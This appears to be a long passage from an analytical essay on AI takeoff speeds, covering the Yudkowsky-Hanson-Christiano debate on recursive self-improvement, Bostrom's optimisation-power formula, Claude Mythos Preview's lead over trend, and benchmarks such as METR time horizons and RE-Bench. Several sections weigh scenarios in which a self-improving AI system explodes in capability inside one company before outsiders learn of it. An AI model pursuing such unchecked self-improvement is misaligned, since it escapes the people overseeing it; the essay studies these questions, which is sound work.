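The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, is an example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could already fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average speed for an ocean liner in 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Planes improved in both speed and range, and by the time one could cross the Atlantic, it did so about four times as fast as the fastest liner. AI Impacts measured this as a jump equal to 351 years of progress, at the earlier rate, in how fast a military payload could cross the ocean. Planes had become faster gradually, but this didn't shorten the crossing until one had enough range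 to make it.

Grace finds the same pattern in intercontinental missiles. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, and the first one to do it was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace thinks someone following the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump, so a jump in usefulness is not always a surprise.

For AI agents, the threshold depends on how easily someone can check the work. Suppose a program can test each result and the agent gets 50 independent attempts at the 500-step task. At 99% reliability per step, it has a 28% chance of succeeding at least once. At 99.5%, the chance is about 99%. Without an automatic check, even a 61% success rate may not be much use, because a person has to find the 39% of results that are wrong. Useful work could therefore appear early and quickly in programming tasks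 with good automatic tests, and much later in research where an expert needs several days to judge a result.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave access only to selected technology and security companies because it was so good at finding ways to break into software. The model scored well above the trend in Anthropic's capability index, AECI, which makes it a good test of the definitions.

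AECI combines scores from hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one number for each model. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models had followed a nearly straight line, rising by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd similarly interprets the result as about six months of progress in two months.

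To look for an acceleration, Anthropic split the trend at a chosen model and compared the slopes before and after. The later slope was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on the model chosen. The highest figure comes from a split at the model just before Mythos Preview, so the later line has only two points. Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because most of the available benchmarks were too easy for it.

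AI Impacts calls a jump a substantial discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, so a five-month lead falls far short. That standard is demanding for a technology that moves this fast. Ten years of progress at the earlier rate would be 136 AECI points. On Epoch AI's public index, which is similar but not directly comparable, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, which were released about a year apart. A jump of two or three years would be a huge event in AI and still be far too small to qualify, so the size of a jump is more informative than whether it meets the standard.

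The most likely explanation for the lead is that Mythos Preview is bigger than Anthropic's earlier models. Todd notes that it cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. Todd also notes that Anthropic may not be able to keep increasing training compute at that rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, doesn't think the model breaks the trend once its size is taken into account, but he considers the renewed ability to make models bigger a break in itself.

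Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research. The people involved told it in interviews that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Their account is compatible with the explanation that the gains came from the model's size, since someone has to work out how to train a larger model well. However, Anthropic told external reviewers more but otherwise kept the details secret, and it was also deciding whether the model had crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can do little to check it.

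On April 16, nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored one point above the old trend line, within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives the model 157 points on the public index, one more than its predecessor. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, takes the return to the trend line as further evidence that size explains Mythos Preview's lead. The return is weaker evidence about whether Mythos Preview was speeding up Anthropic's research, because the company had had little time to use it in building Opus 4.7.

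Whether Mythos Preview was a jump depends on the trend used for comparison. Outside estimates that convert its AECI score to Epoch's scale put it roughly on the industry-wide trend. Anthropic's earlier models had trailed OpenAI's on that index, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead. Mowshowitz still prefers to compare Claude models with each other, because they probably share the same weaknesses on the index.

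Mythos Preview also surprised outsiders. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, dates the first internal use of an early version to February 24, six weeks before the announcement. Even after the announcement, most people couldn't use it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company admitted Opus 4.7, its new public model, was weaker. At the end of May, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 still did not surpass Mythos Preview. The public didn't get a next-generation model until Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards.

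In cybersecurity, a modest lead on the general index coincided with a large change in useful work. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* collects reports from companies with early access. Palo Alto Networks said that Mythos Preview and other leading models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses) in under three weeks. Mozilla judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of vulnerability. These companies were Anthropic's partners, but their reports are what one would expect when a model crosses a threshold in a field where it is easy to check whether an attack works.

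### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

One model can't establish a faster trend, so a better test uses several years of models from many companies. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published on the same day as Opus 4.7, used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index; the research organisation METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time; a combined index of mathematics tests; and WeirdML V2, in which models write programs to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

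Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch tested each curve's predictions. It fitted the curve to the early data only, compared its predictions with the following six months, and repeated this with a little more data each time. It also checked whether leaving out some of the data changed which curve ranked first.

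Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Many of the historical trends that AI Impacts studied also had both a jump and a faster rate afterward.

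Several continuously accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well as a single change of pace did, so Epoch couldn't settle on a precise growth rate. The two patterns can look similar over a few years but lead to different forecasts. After a single change of pace, progress would stay steady at the new rate, whereas on a hyperbola it would soon rise extremely steeply.

The acceleration doesn't imply that AI was improving itself. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, before agents did much of the work at AI companies. Epoch links the acceleration to reinforcement learning and to letting models compute for longer before answering. People can speed up progress by finding a better method, as they have many times before.

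WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its data best. This result is interesting because WeirdML is arguably the closest of the four measures to the everyday work of building models, but Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The test also allows just five attempts and no outside tools, conditions companies have not focused on in training. The other three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the answers, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

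## Arguments for a jump and for gradual change

People found the methods behind the faster progress that Epoch AI measured, so the trend can't show what would happen if AI systems found them instead. Researchers have argued about that question since late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated it on a shared blog, an exchange they later turned into a book. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself far beyond human ability very quickly, which he called "FOOM". Hanson also expected rapid change once AI could replace most workers, but he thought it would be spread across the world instead of concentrated in one system.

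### Returns on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008), one of his posts in the debate, compares self-improvement to a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same amount every year, while one who uses it to buy more bonds gets compound growth. For decades, people had improved computers while their own brains stayed the same. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd if progress followed the same curve once computers that were themselves improving did the research. He expected such a loop to either peter out or grow explosively, because growth at a pace that people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

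Readers challenged this in the comments. Yudkowsky replied to one that human timescales are a narrow band among all possible speeds, much as livable temperatures are rare in the universe. The reader answered that AI would start on a human timescale anyway, because people would do the early work on it and it would depend on the human economy for parts. That prediction has been largely accurate so far. Another reader pointed out that compound growth can have any rate, so the equation has no dividing line between fast and slow. Without an estimate of the rate, nobody can tell whether the loop would take days or decades.

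In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the size of the returns on self-improvement as an open problem and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor. A nuclear chain reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies out if k is below 1. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team let k reach 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the reaction had reached the same k without relying on the delayed neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

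The speed of an AI's self-improvement would depend on how much each round adds and how long a round takes. Yudkowsky expected short rounds, because an AI could rewrite its own code or rent existing computers without waiting for new chip factories. He noted that an investment that grows 0.1% an hour is far better than one that grows 100-fold in a year. Compounded over a year, the hourly gains come to more than 6,000-fold.

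In his reply, *Foom Debate, Again* (2013), Hanson grants that AIs able to redesign minds would be something new. But he argues that dozens of new factors have affected growth over the last few million years, while growth rates have risen suddenly and lastingly only three times, so one more factor probably won't cause another such rise. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), a review of the reasons to expect a jump on the way to human-level AI, similarly finds that feedback loops are common but rarely come to dominate.

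Yudkowsky distrusts historical comparisons because everyone chooses a different one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil compares AI to the steady improvement of computer chips, Hanson compares it to the arrival of agriculture, and one critic compared it to failed prophecies of a new world. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't strengthen Yudkowsky's own estimate. He had no measurements of what AI systems gain from working on AI, and his main evidence was the evolution of the human brain.

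### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the dispute a simple form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide, presents it:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a system starts at level 10, its developers supply 10 units of optimisation power, and its recalcitrance is 10. It then gains one level a year. Now suppose the system takes over all the work, with optimisation power equal to its current level. What happens next depends on the recalcitrance:

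| Who does the work | Recalcitrance | Level after 10 years | Level after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Stays at 10 | 20 | 40 |
| The system | Stays at 10 | 27 | 201 |
| The system | Rises in proportion to its level | 20 | 40 |
| The system | Rises with the square of its level | 17 | 26 |

A system that does all its own research can therefore improve explosively, steadily, or more slowly than it did when people were in charge. None of these curves contains a jump, because in every row the system still gains one level a year at the moment of the handover. A jump requires a sudden increase in optimisation power or a sudden drop in recalcitrance.

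Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, could drop if researchers found a key insight late or if the system could suddenly use large amounts of hardware or text. He thought optimisation power, the effort applied to improving the system, could rise as people became excited about a project, and again as the system improved itself. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, one participant found the reasons for low recalcitrance weak, so the case for a fast takeoff had to depend on an enormous rise in optimisation power. The participant noted that projects often attract more effort without ever rivalling the rest of the world.

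### The ape comparison

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky raises the possibility that intelligence may have a threshold beyond which a small addition makes a mind far more powerful. He points out that humans and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, but only humans have been to the Moon. He calls this only a light suggestion of a threshold, because the two lines have been separate long enough to change a good deal.

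In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argues more carefully from brain size. The human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's and uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing returns, a more efficient brain design should have led to smaller brains that did the same work with less energy. Instead, brains grew as their design improved. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution ten times as long as the one before. This is decent evidence against the view that every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, but, as he admits, we can infer very little from it about how large the returns are.

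Christiano replies in *Takeoff speeds* that evolution was not selecting for what humans later did. Natural selection favours survival and reproduction, and a trait it does not select for can change very quickly as a by-product. Chimpanzees are useless at technology because they were never selected for it. AI developers, however, measure how useful their systems are and work to improve that, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets a group build up knowledge.

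Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) revisited these arguments in an online discussion that starts with Yudkowsky's comments on the essay. Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance, because showing that AI developers work differently from evolution doesn't show that their progress will be smooth. He argued that if a few genetic changes gave humans so many new abilities, there must be designs in which a small change has very wide effects, and AI developers might stumble on one. In his 2013 paper, which also discusses language, he accepts that starting to accumulate knowledge may be a one-time gain, but suggests that people have barely begun to benefit from it. AIs could copy whole skills from one another, which people can't do.

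*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, though its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. A commenter on the related post *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* accepts that evolution probably missed some simple and powerful changes, but asks why human developers would miss them too. This seems the right question, because AI companies constantly test small changes and measure the effects. They would probably find a powerful one early, while their systems were still weak. The exception is a change that helps only very large models, because developers usually test ideas on small ones.

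The comparison therefore makes a jump conceivable without making it likely. Also, unlike early humans, language models learn from text that people have accumulated over centuries. They have already gained much of the benefit of shared knowledge, and they gained it over several generations of models.

### A missing insight

If intelligence depends on one simple idea that nobody has found yet, AI could improve enormously on the day someone finds it. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. To expect one here, we would need a reason to think that intelligence is simpler than other inventions. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion similarly argues that any project could have an insight that comes after everything else is in place, but that such insights seldom matter on a large scale.

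Yudkowsky's favourite example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go without studying human games and played better as a result. He took how fast it improved as evidence that AI could advance suddenly even without improving its own design. Hanson's *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, written about a decade after the original debate, compares this to a single big earthquake, which shouldn't much change our estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, though two in a row would be stronger evidence.

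Reasoning models are a later example, and a more relevant one, because they improved at many kinds of task. Their arrival brought the jump and the acceleration that Epoch AI measured. But the jump was far smaller than ten years of earlier progress, and people had time to study and use the models that followed.

A commenter on Hanson's essay offers a harder case, the first nuclear bomb. Many separate improvements went into it, and none added to the explosive yield on its own, but together they raised it from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. A missing insight would have the same effect in AI if systems were useless without it. Today's systems plainly aren't useless, so whatever they still lack is not something that all AI research work depends on.

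### Unused computers and unread text

A jump could also come from computing power that already exists. During the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky wrote that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting AI right could cause "a huge, discontinuous jolt". In 2013 he warned that a group might get exciting early results from a self-improving AI and then run it on a hundred thousand times as much computing power. The extra hardware could make every improvement more valuable and push k from below 1 to above 1. He saw no way to estimate how likely this was.

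Bostrom similarly suggested that an AI that reached human level and could read very fast would learn a great deal from the internet. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why such an AI wouldn't already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. The participant also thought that if hardware was cheap and helpful, developers would use plenty of it long before their systems reached human level.

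That is more or less what happened. Developers trained language models on huge amounts of text when the models could barely hold a conversation, and they already spend heavily on computing. There is no longer a huge stock of idle computers that no one has tried using for AI.

A better algorithm could still suddenly make busy computers far more productive. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute already grows about tenfold a year, so an algorithm that made every chip ten times as productive would be worth about one year of progress. A jump of ten years, the smallest that AI Impacts would call substantial, would require a ten-billion-fold gain. Even a one-year jump would matter a great deal to competitors, but faster ordinary progress makes it harder for any discovery to stand out.

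A related argument is that once developers have built one human-level AI, they can run a vast number of copies, which looks like a sudden increase in the world's intelligence. But copying can only amplify a jump that has some other cause. AI Impacts compares this to a new audio player. Anyone can copy the program onto millions of computers at once, but on each of them it replaces a slightly worse player.

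### Hanson's many small innovations

Hanson bases his argument for gradual change on research about innovation in general, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. According to Open Philanthropy's (2016) notes of a conversation with him, he thinks complex systems, from organisms to software, mostly improve through small changes to many details, and that the brain is probably similar. A company may make dramatic gains from an innovation, but usually only within its own industry.

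A sudden local explosion would have to break this pattern. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's account of such an explosion, in which a small team with one AI system and a tiny share of the world's resources would have to find a big innovation in AI design and use it to pull ahead quickly. If progress instead consists of thousands of small improvements, no small team will find enough of them, and other teams will find many of the same ones.

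Hanson also proposed a test: if progress in machine learning came in unusually large lumps, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. Citations follow much the same distribution in most fields, and he expected machine learning to be no exception. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* reports his view that, by this measure, academic progress is not lumpy in any field. The test is not very strong, as Hanson partly recognised. Citations might depend on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case their distribution would look the same however large the biggest advances were.

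Hanson was right that most gains come from small changes. Anthropic attributes much of AI's progress to an accumulation of such changes, as do Genewein and colleagues. He was less right about how narrow the gains would be. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, he discusses Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, often from different companies. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that systems which learn a whole task usually beat systems that people assemble from parts. Shah's view fits the later history better, because a single language model can now write programs, translate and answer medical questions. Unlike a better method for making steel, an improvement to such a model can help with all these tasks at once.

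An AI company could also build up a lead without any single breakthrough by keeping hundreds of small innovations secret, and automated researchers might help it find them faster than its competitors could. Hanson's evidence is stronger against one big leap than against one company steadily pulling ahead.

### Christiano's slightly worse system

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, so people would put it to work, and it would already be transforming the economy when the better one arrived. He therefore expects a slow takeoff, which he defines by the growth of world output. His argument doesn't depend on how innovations are distributed.

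Economic incentives support his view, as a thought experiment by AI Impacts illustrates. Suppose guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceeded 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, perhaps until a fast gun cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. Similarly, if AI companies can see that an ability would be very valuable, they will pay a great deal to get it early, in an expensive and clumsy form.

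Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system usually comes before a better one but denies that its impact is only slightly smaller. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining, but this was of no use. He argues that AlphaGo contained only a little new technology yet broke the trend in computer Go. He also implies that no cryptocurrency with nearly all the ideas behind Bitcoin came out a year earlier and carried a tenth as many transactions.

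These examples show that Christiano's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise alone, but not whether AI has a similar threshold. A reactor either sustains a chain reaction or doesn't, and a currency is worth little until many people use it. But an AI that does half of a programmer's job well saves that programmer time even if nobody else uses it. A threshold is more plausible for unsupervised work, because an AI that isn't quite reliable enough to work alone may have to wait for approval at every step.

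Yudkowsky also objects that regulation and slow adoption could keep weaker AI from having much effect on the economy, so that world output grew normally until an AI became powerful enough to bypass these barriers. His example is vaccines, which scientists could already design in about a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up their delivery. Normal economic growth therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky, nor does it yet refute Christiano, whose prediction is about a later period.

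### What piecemeal automation has changed

AI companies have automated their research in pieces, moving from chatbots to agents. As Christiano would have predicted, they used the system they had at every stage instead of waiting for a better one.

In February 2026, Dean Ball's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* argued that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen "in one recognizably discrete event". Ball wrote that, in an important sense, it was already happening, almost entirely out of public view. He did not claim to know how large its effects would be. Automated research might bring familiar kinds of progress sooner, which the public might hardly notice. Ball compared this to watching one Bugatti pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, a difference that is enormous to a racing expert but barely visible to a bystander. Or it might produce a change that anyone would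 notice, as if the second car had taught itself to fly.

This history weakens several arguments for a jump. Leading models cost so much to train that a small team with a secret insight now looks unlikely to start an intelligence explosion. Little hardware still sits idle, and models have already trained on most of the available text. AI also didn't need one last missing part before it could contribute to AI research, since systems with obvious gaps in their abilities already write most of the new code at several leading companies.

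Yudkowsky's argument about reinvestment is largely unaffected, because it concerns systems that direct their own improvement, and no company has disclosed one. A gradual start is poor evidence about what such systems would do. In the example with Bostrom's formula, the explosive system reaches level 11.05 after one year, while the one that people improve reaches 11. The two would be hard to tell apart at that point, but after 30 years the explosive system is five times as capable as the other.

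A few other possibilities remain because they concern the stage after full automation, or the approach to it. Automated researchers could find an insight that people have missed and immediately apply it to far more hardware than existed in 2008. Progress might also surge when AI takes over the last human task. Christiano's slightly worse system would probably still come first, but it might come only weeks earlier and never leave the company that built it. Outsiders would then have little time to use it, or even to learn that it existed.

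## Professional competence on well-specified machine-learning tasks

AI companies could automate their research piece by piece because AI systems became good enough at some parts of it. The argument's first premise is that AI can match professionals at this work, and whether that is true depends heavily on how people compare them.

A claim that AI has reached "professional level" means little until we know who the professional is, how long each side worked, what the work cost, and how much of the problem someone had already solved by specifying it. Suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to write a program that removes near-copies from a set of training documents. A good programmer who has never seen the company's code might need a day for the same job, and the engineer who maintains that code might need an hour. If the agent used $3,000 worth of computing, the engineer is still the better choice.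 The comparison also leaves out the work of finding out that near-copies were the problem, which may have been the hardest part.

In many tests, agents now match or beat skilled people on tasks that have a clear goal and a result that a program can score. Few of these tests compare the two on equal terms.

### OpenAI's thresholds and its "research intern"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on which capabilities require extra safeguards, defines two levels of AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level means that AI research is fully automated. OpenAI would infer this either from an agent that outperforms human research scientists or from models improving by a generation in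 a fifth of the time it took in 2024, if that pace lasts for several months.

No test measures these levels directly, so OpenAI sets "indicative" thresholds on several tests and then makes a judgment. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) puts all three GPT-5.6 models below High, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 3, 2026) does the same for GPT-6 Astra. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model that OpenAI released to customers after judging it High, while GPT-6.2 Sol remained below High. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, wasn't surprised by the judgment and credited OpenAI for admitting it.

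OpenAI also has a less formal standard, the "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. On September 6, the company announced that it had reached this goal, which it had set the previous autumn. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

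Over the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition allows for this with the words "under human direction", since interns have supervisors. But it gives no success rate and no limit on how much help the system may receive, so outsiders can't easily tell when a system has met it. OpenAI made the announcement three days after publishing its verdict that GPT-6 Astra was below High. The two judgments don't conflict, because a system can be useful for tasks that someone has already planned and still fall well short of an experienced engineer.

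### People and agents on the same clock

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, is the best-known attempt at a fair comparison between human experts and AI agents. Both worked on the same seven research-engineering problems, with the same scoring. The problems include speeding up a program that runs on an AI chip and using small experiments to predict the best settings for a large training run. METR recruited 61 human experts, who made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

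With two hours per problem, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained much less from extra time.

That result is out of date because the agents ran on 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, and later models can manage much longer tasks. The method has dated less than the numbers. It compares people and agents across a range of budgets to find the point at which people overtake the agents.

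METR has since introduced a similar measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon". This is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement for the same cost, including the cost of computing for experiments. The agent is more cost-effective below that budget, and the person is above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, in 82 steps.

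METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record. By both estimates, each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six AI models then started from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise, but GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

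METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain, and newer models may do better. But the contest is a demanding test because volunteers had already found the easy improvements. Contributors spent most of their own time on ideas that failed. The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but found many of them unoriginal.

### METR's time horizon

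RE-Bench compares people and agents on a few problems. METR's time horizon uses many more tasks and measures each by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists deliberate attempts to fool it takes about four hours. A 16-hour horizon refers to the human's time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

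Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR times people on the tasks and runs each model about eight times on every task. It then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/H)ᵇ)

where t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon, and b is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half, whatever the value of b.

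The figures below come from Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* and *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
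| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About one work week |

METR originally found that the time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. But *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post about the revision, put the recent doubling time at around 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used so much of the available computing power that companies could no longer scale it up quickly.

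The slowdown hadn't arrived by November 2026, when METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal, citing The Information, puts the new doubling time at about 3.6 months.

Individual time-horizon estimates are much less certain than the trend. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and others that it can't, and by spring 2026 it was running out of hard ones. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, and Lee reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The November update added much longer tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains, but the times people need to complete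 them are estimates.

The result also depends on which humans are timed. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times as fast. A task rated at 16 hours could then take the right specialist under two. This would hardly change the growth rate, but it matters when comparing an agent with a company's own staff, who know the code they work on.

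### Why 80% reliability shortens the horizon so much

Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. The tasks it completes four times out of five are about a tenth as long as those it completes half the time.

If every step of a task carried the same small risk of an uncorrected mistake, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons would be much smaller. The 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or roughly an hour and a half for Opus 4.5. The measured gap suggests that length is only part of what makes a task hard. Some short tasks contain something the model can't do, while some long ones are mostly routine. The fitted curve of success rate against task length is therefore shallow, so a slightly higher success rate requires much shorter tasks.

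With these two figures, the formula gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of about 92% on five-minute tasks, 72% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks. Extrapolating the curve to higher success rates gives a 95% horizon of about two minutes, but this estimate depends heavily on the curve's shape. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that there are no data at 95% or 99%, and that a graph based on 50% success shows nothing about reliable work.

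A 50% success rate is an arbitrary threshold and a low one for many jobs, but METR can estimate the middle of the curve more precisely than its ends. The 50% threshold is also more useful than it sounds when an agent can make several attempts and check them with an automatic test.

The gap between the two horizons also varies. Commenters on the forum post noticed that the 80% horizon had recently grown more slowly than the 50% horizon, although the two had previously risen together. One reported that some METR staff suspected noise in the latest 50% estimates. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours, about nine times the figure for Opus 4.5, while the 50% horizon rose from nearly five hours to at least 16. The comparison is rough because METR changed some of its tasks between the two measurements, but reliability seems to have improved.

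### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every new model the same small research engineering task. The model has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast, and calls Mythos Preview's result superhuman.

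Claude's progress on this task can probably be described as a sudden rise to professional competence. A year earlier, Claude still did worse than a person could in a working day, and it then improved about 17-fold on a fixed test. But the human benchmark is a fourfold speed-up in a day, which doesn't show how far an expert would get in a month.

How much an agent can speed up training also depends heavily on how optimised the code already is. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers made training 33 times as fast over about two years, and models as recent as Opus 4.8 could then improve on that by only about 1.5%. Anthropic's test uses different code, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But both results would make sense if agents are extremely good at finding known kinds of improvement in code that nobody has optimised, and much worse at finding new kinds after many experts have tried.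 Both abilities are useful in an AI company, which has a lot of code that nobody has had time to speed up.

The choice of scale can change how large an improvement looks. OpenAI uses its own version of the NanoGPT task, with one chip, and scores a solution by the share of training time it removes. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast as the starting code. On that scale, a fourfold speed-up would score 75% and a 52-fold speed-up 98%. GPT-6 Astra outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, but OpenAI warns that success with a small training run doesn't demonstrate an ability to design and operate one for a leading model.

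### Competitions, debugging and post-training

In 2024 OpenAI introduced MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given problem. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one against the human entrants. The best agent at the time earned a medal in about 17% of the competitions.

Two years later, much smaller models can do well on the benchmark's easier Lite version. Without special training, a 35-billion-parameter language model won medals in 39% of attempts. *Frontis-MA1* reports that training it on machine-learning engineering raised this to 61%, and a better search method raised it to 71%, higher than GPT-5.5 scored with OpenAI's Codex agent. On average, its solutions ranked ahead of about 81% of human entrants. Each attempt had 12 hours on one consumer graphics card.

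The result depends as much on search as on the model. The search method records earlier programs and their scores, and the model repeatedly drafts new programs and improves, repairs and combines earlier ones. This works well in a competition because every attempt gets a score, and searching through many attempts can make up for a good deal of weak judgment by the model.

A Kaggle medal is also an imperfect measure of professional competence. Entrants range from students to full-time specialists, and some spend weeks on a problem. Winning solutions often end up online, so a model may have been trained on them. The Frontis team removed the benchmark's competitions from its own training data but could not control what the original language model had already learned.

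MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI's new version of the benchmark, has 72 problems and replaces many old competitions with ones from 2025 and 2026. It now compares agents with an AI system instead of with people. OpenAI gives that system extra computing power to produce a range of strong solutions, then ranks each agent's solution against them. This can still distinguish between two very good agents, but it can't show how either would do against a professional.

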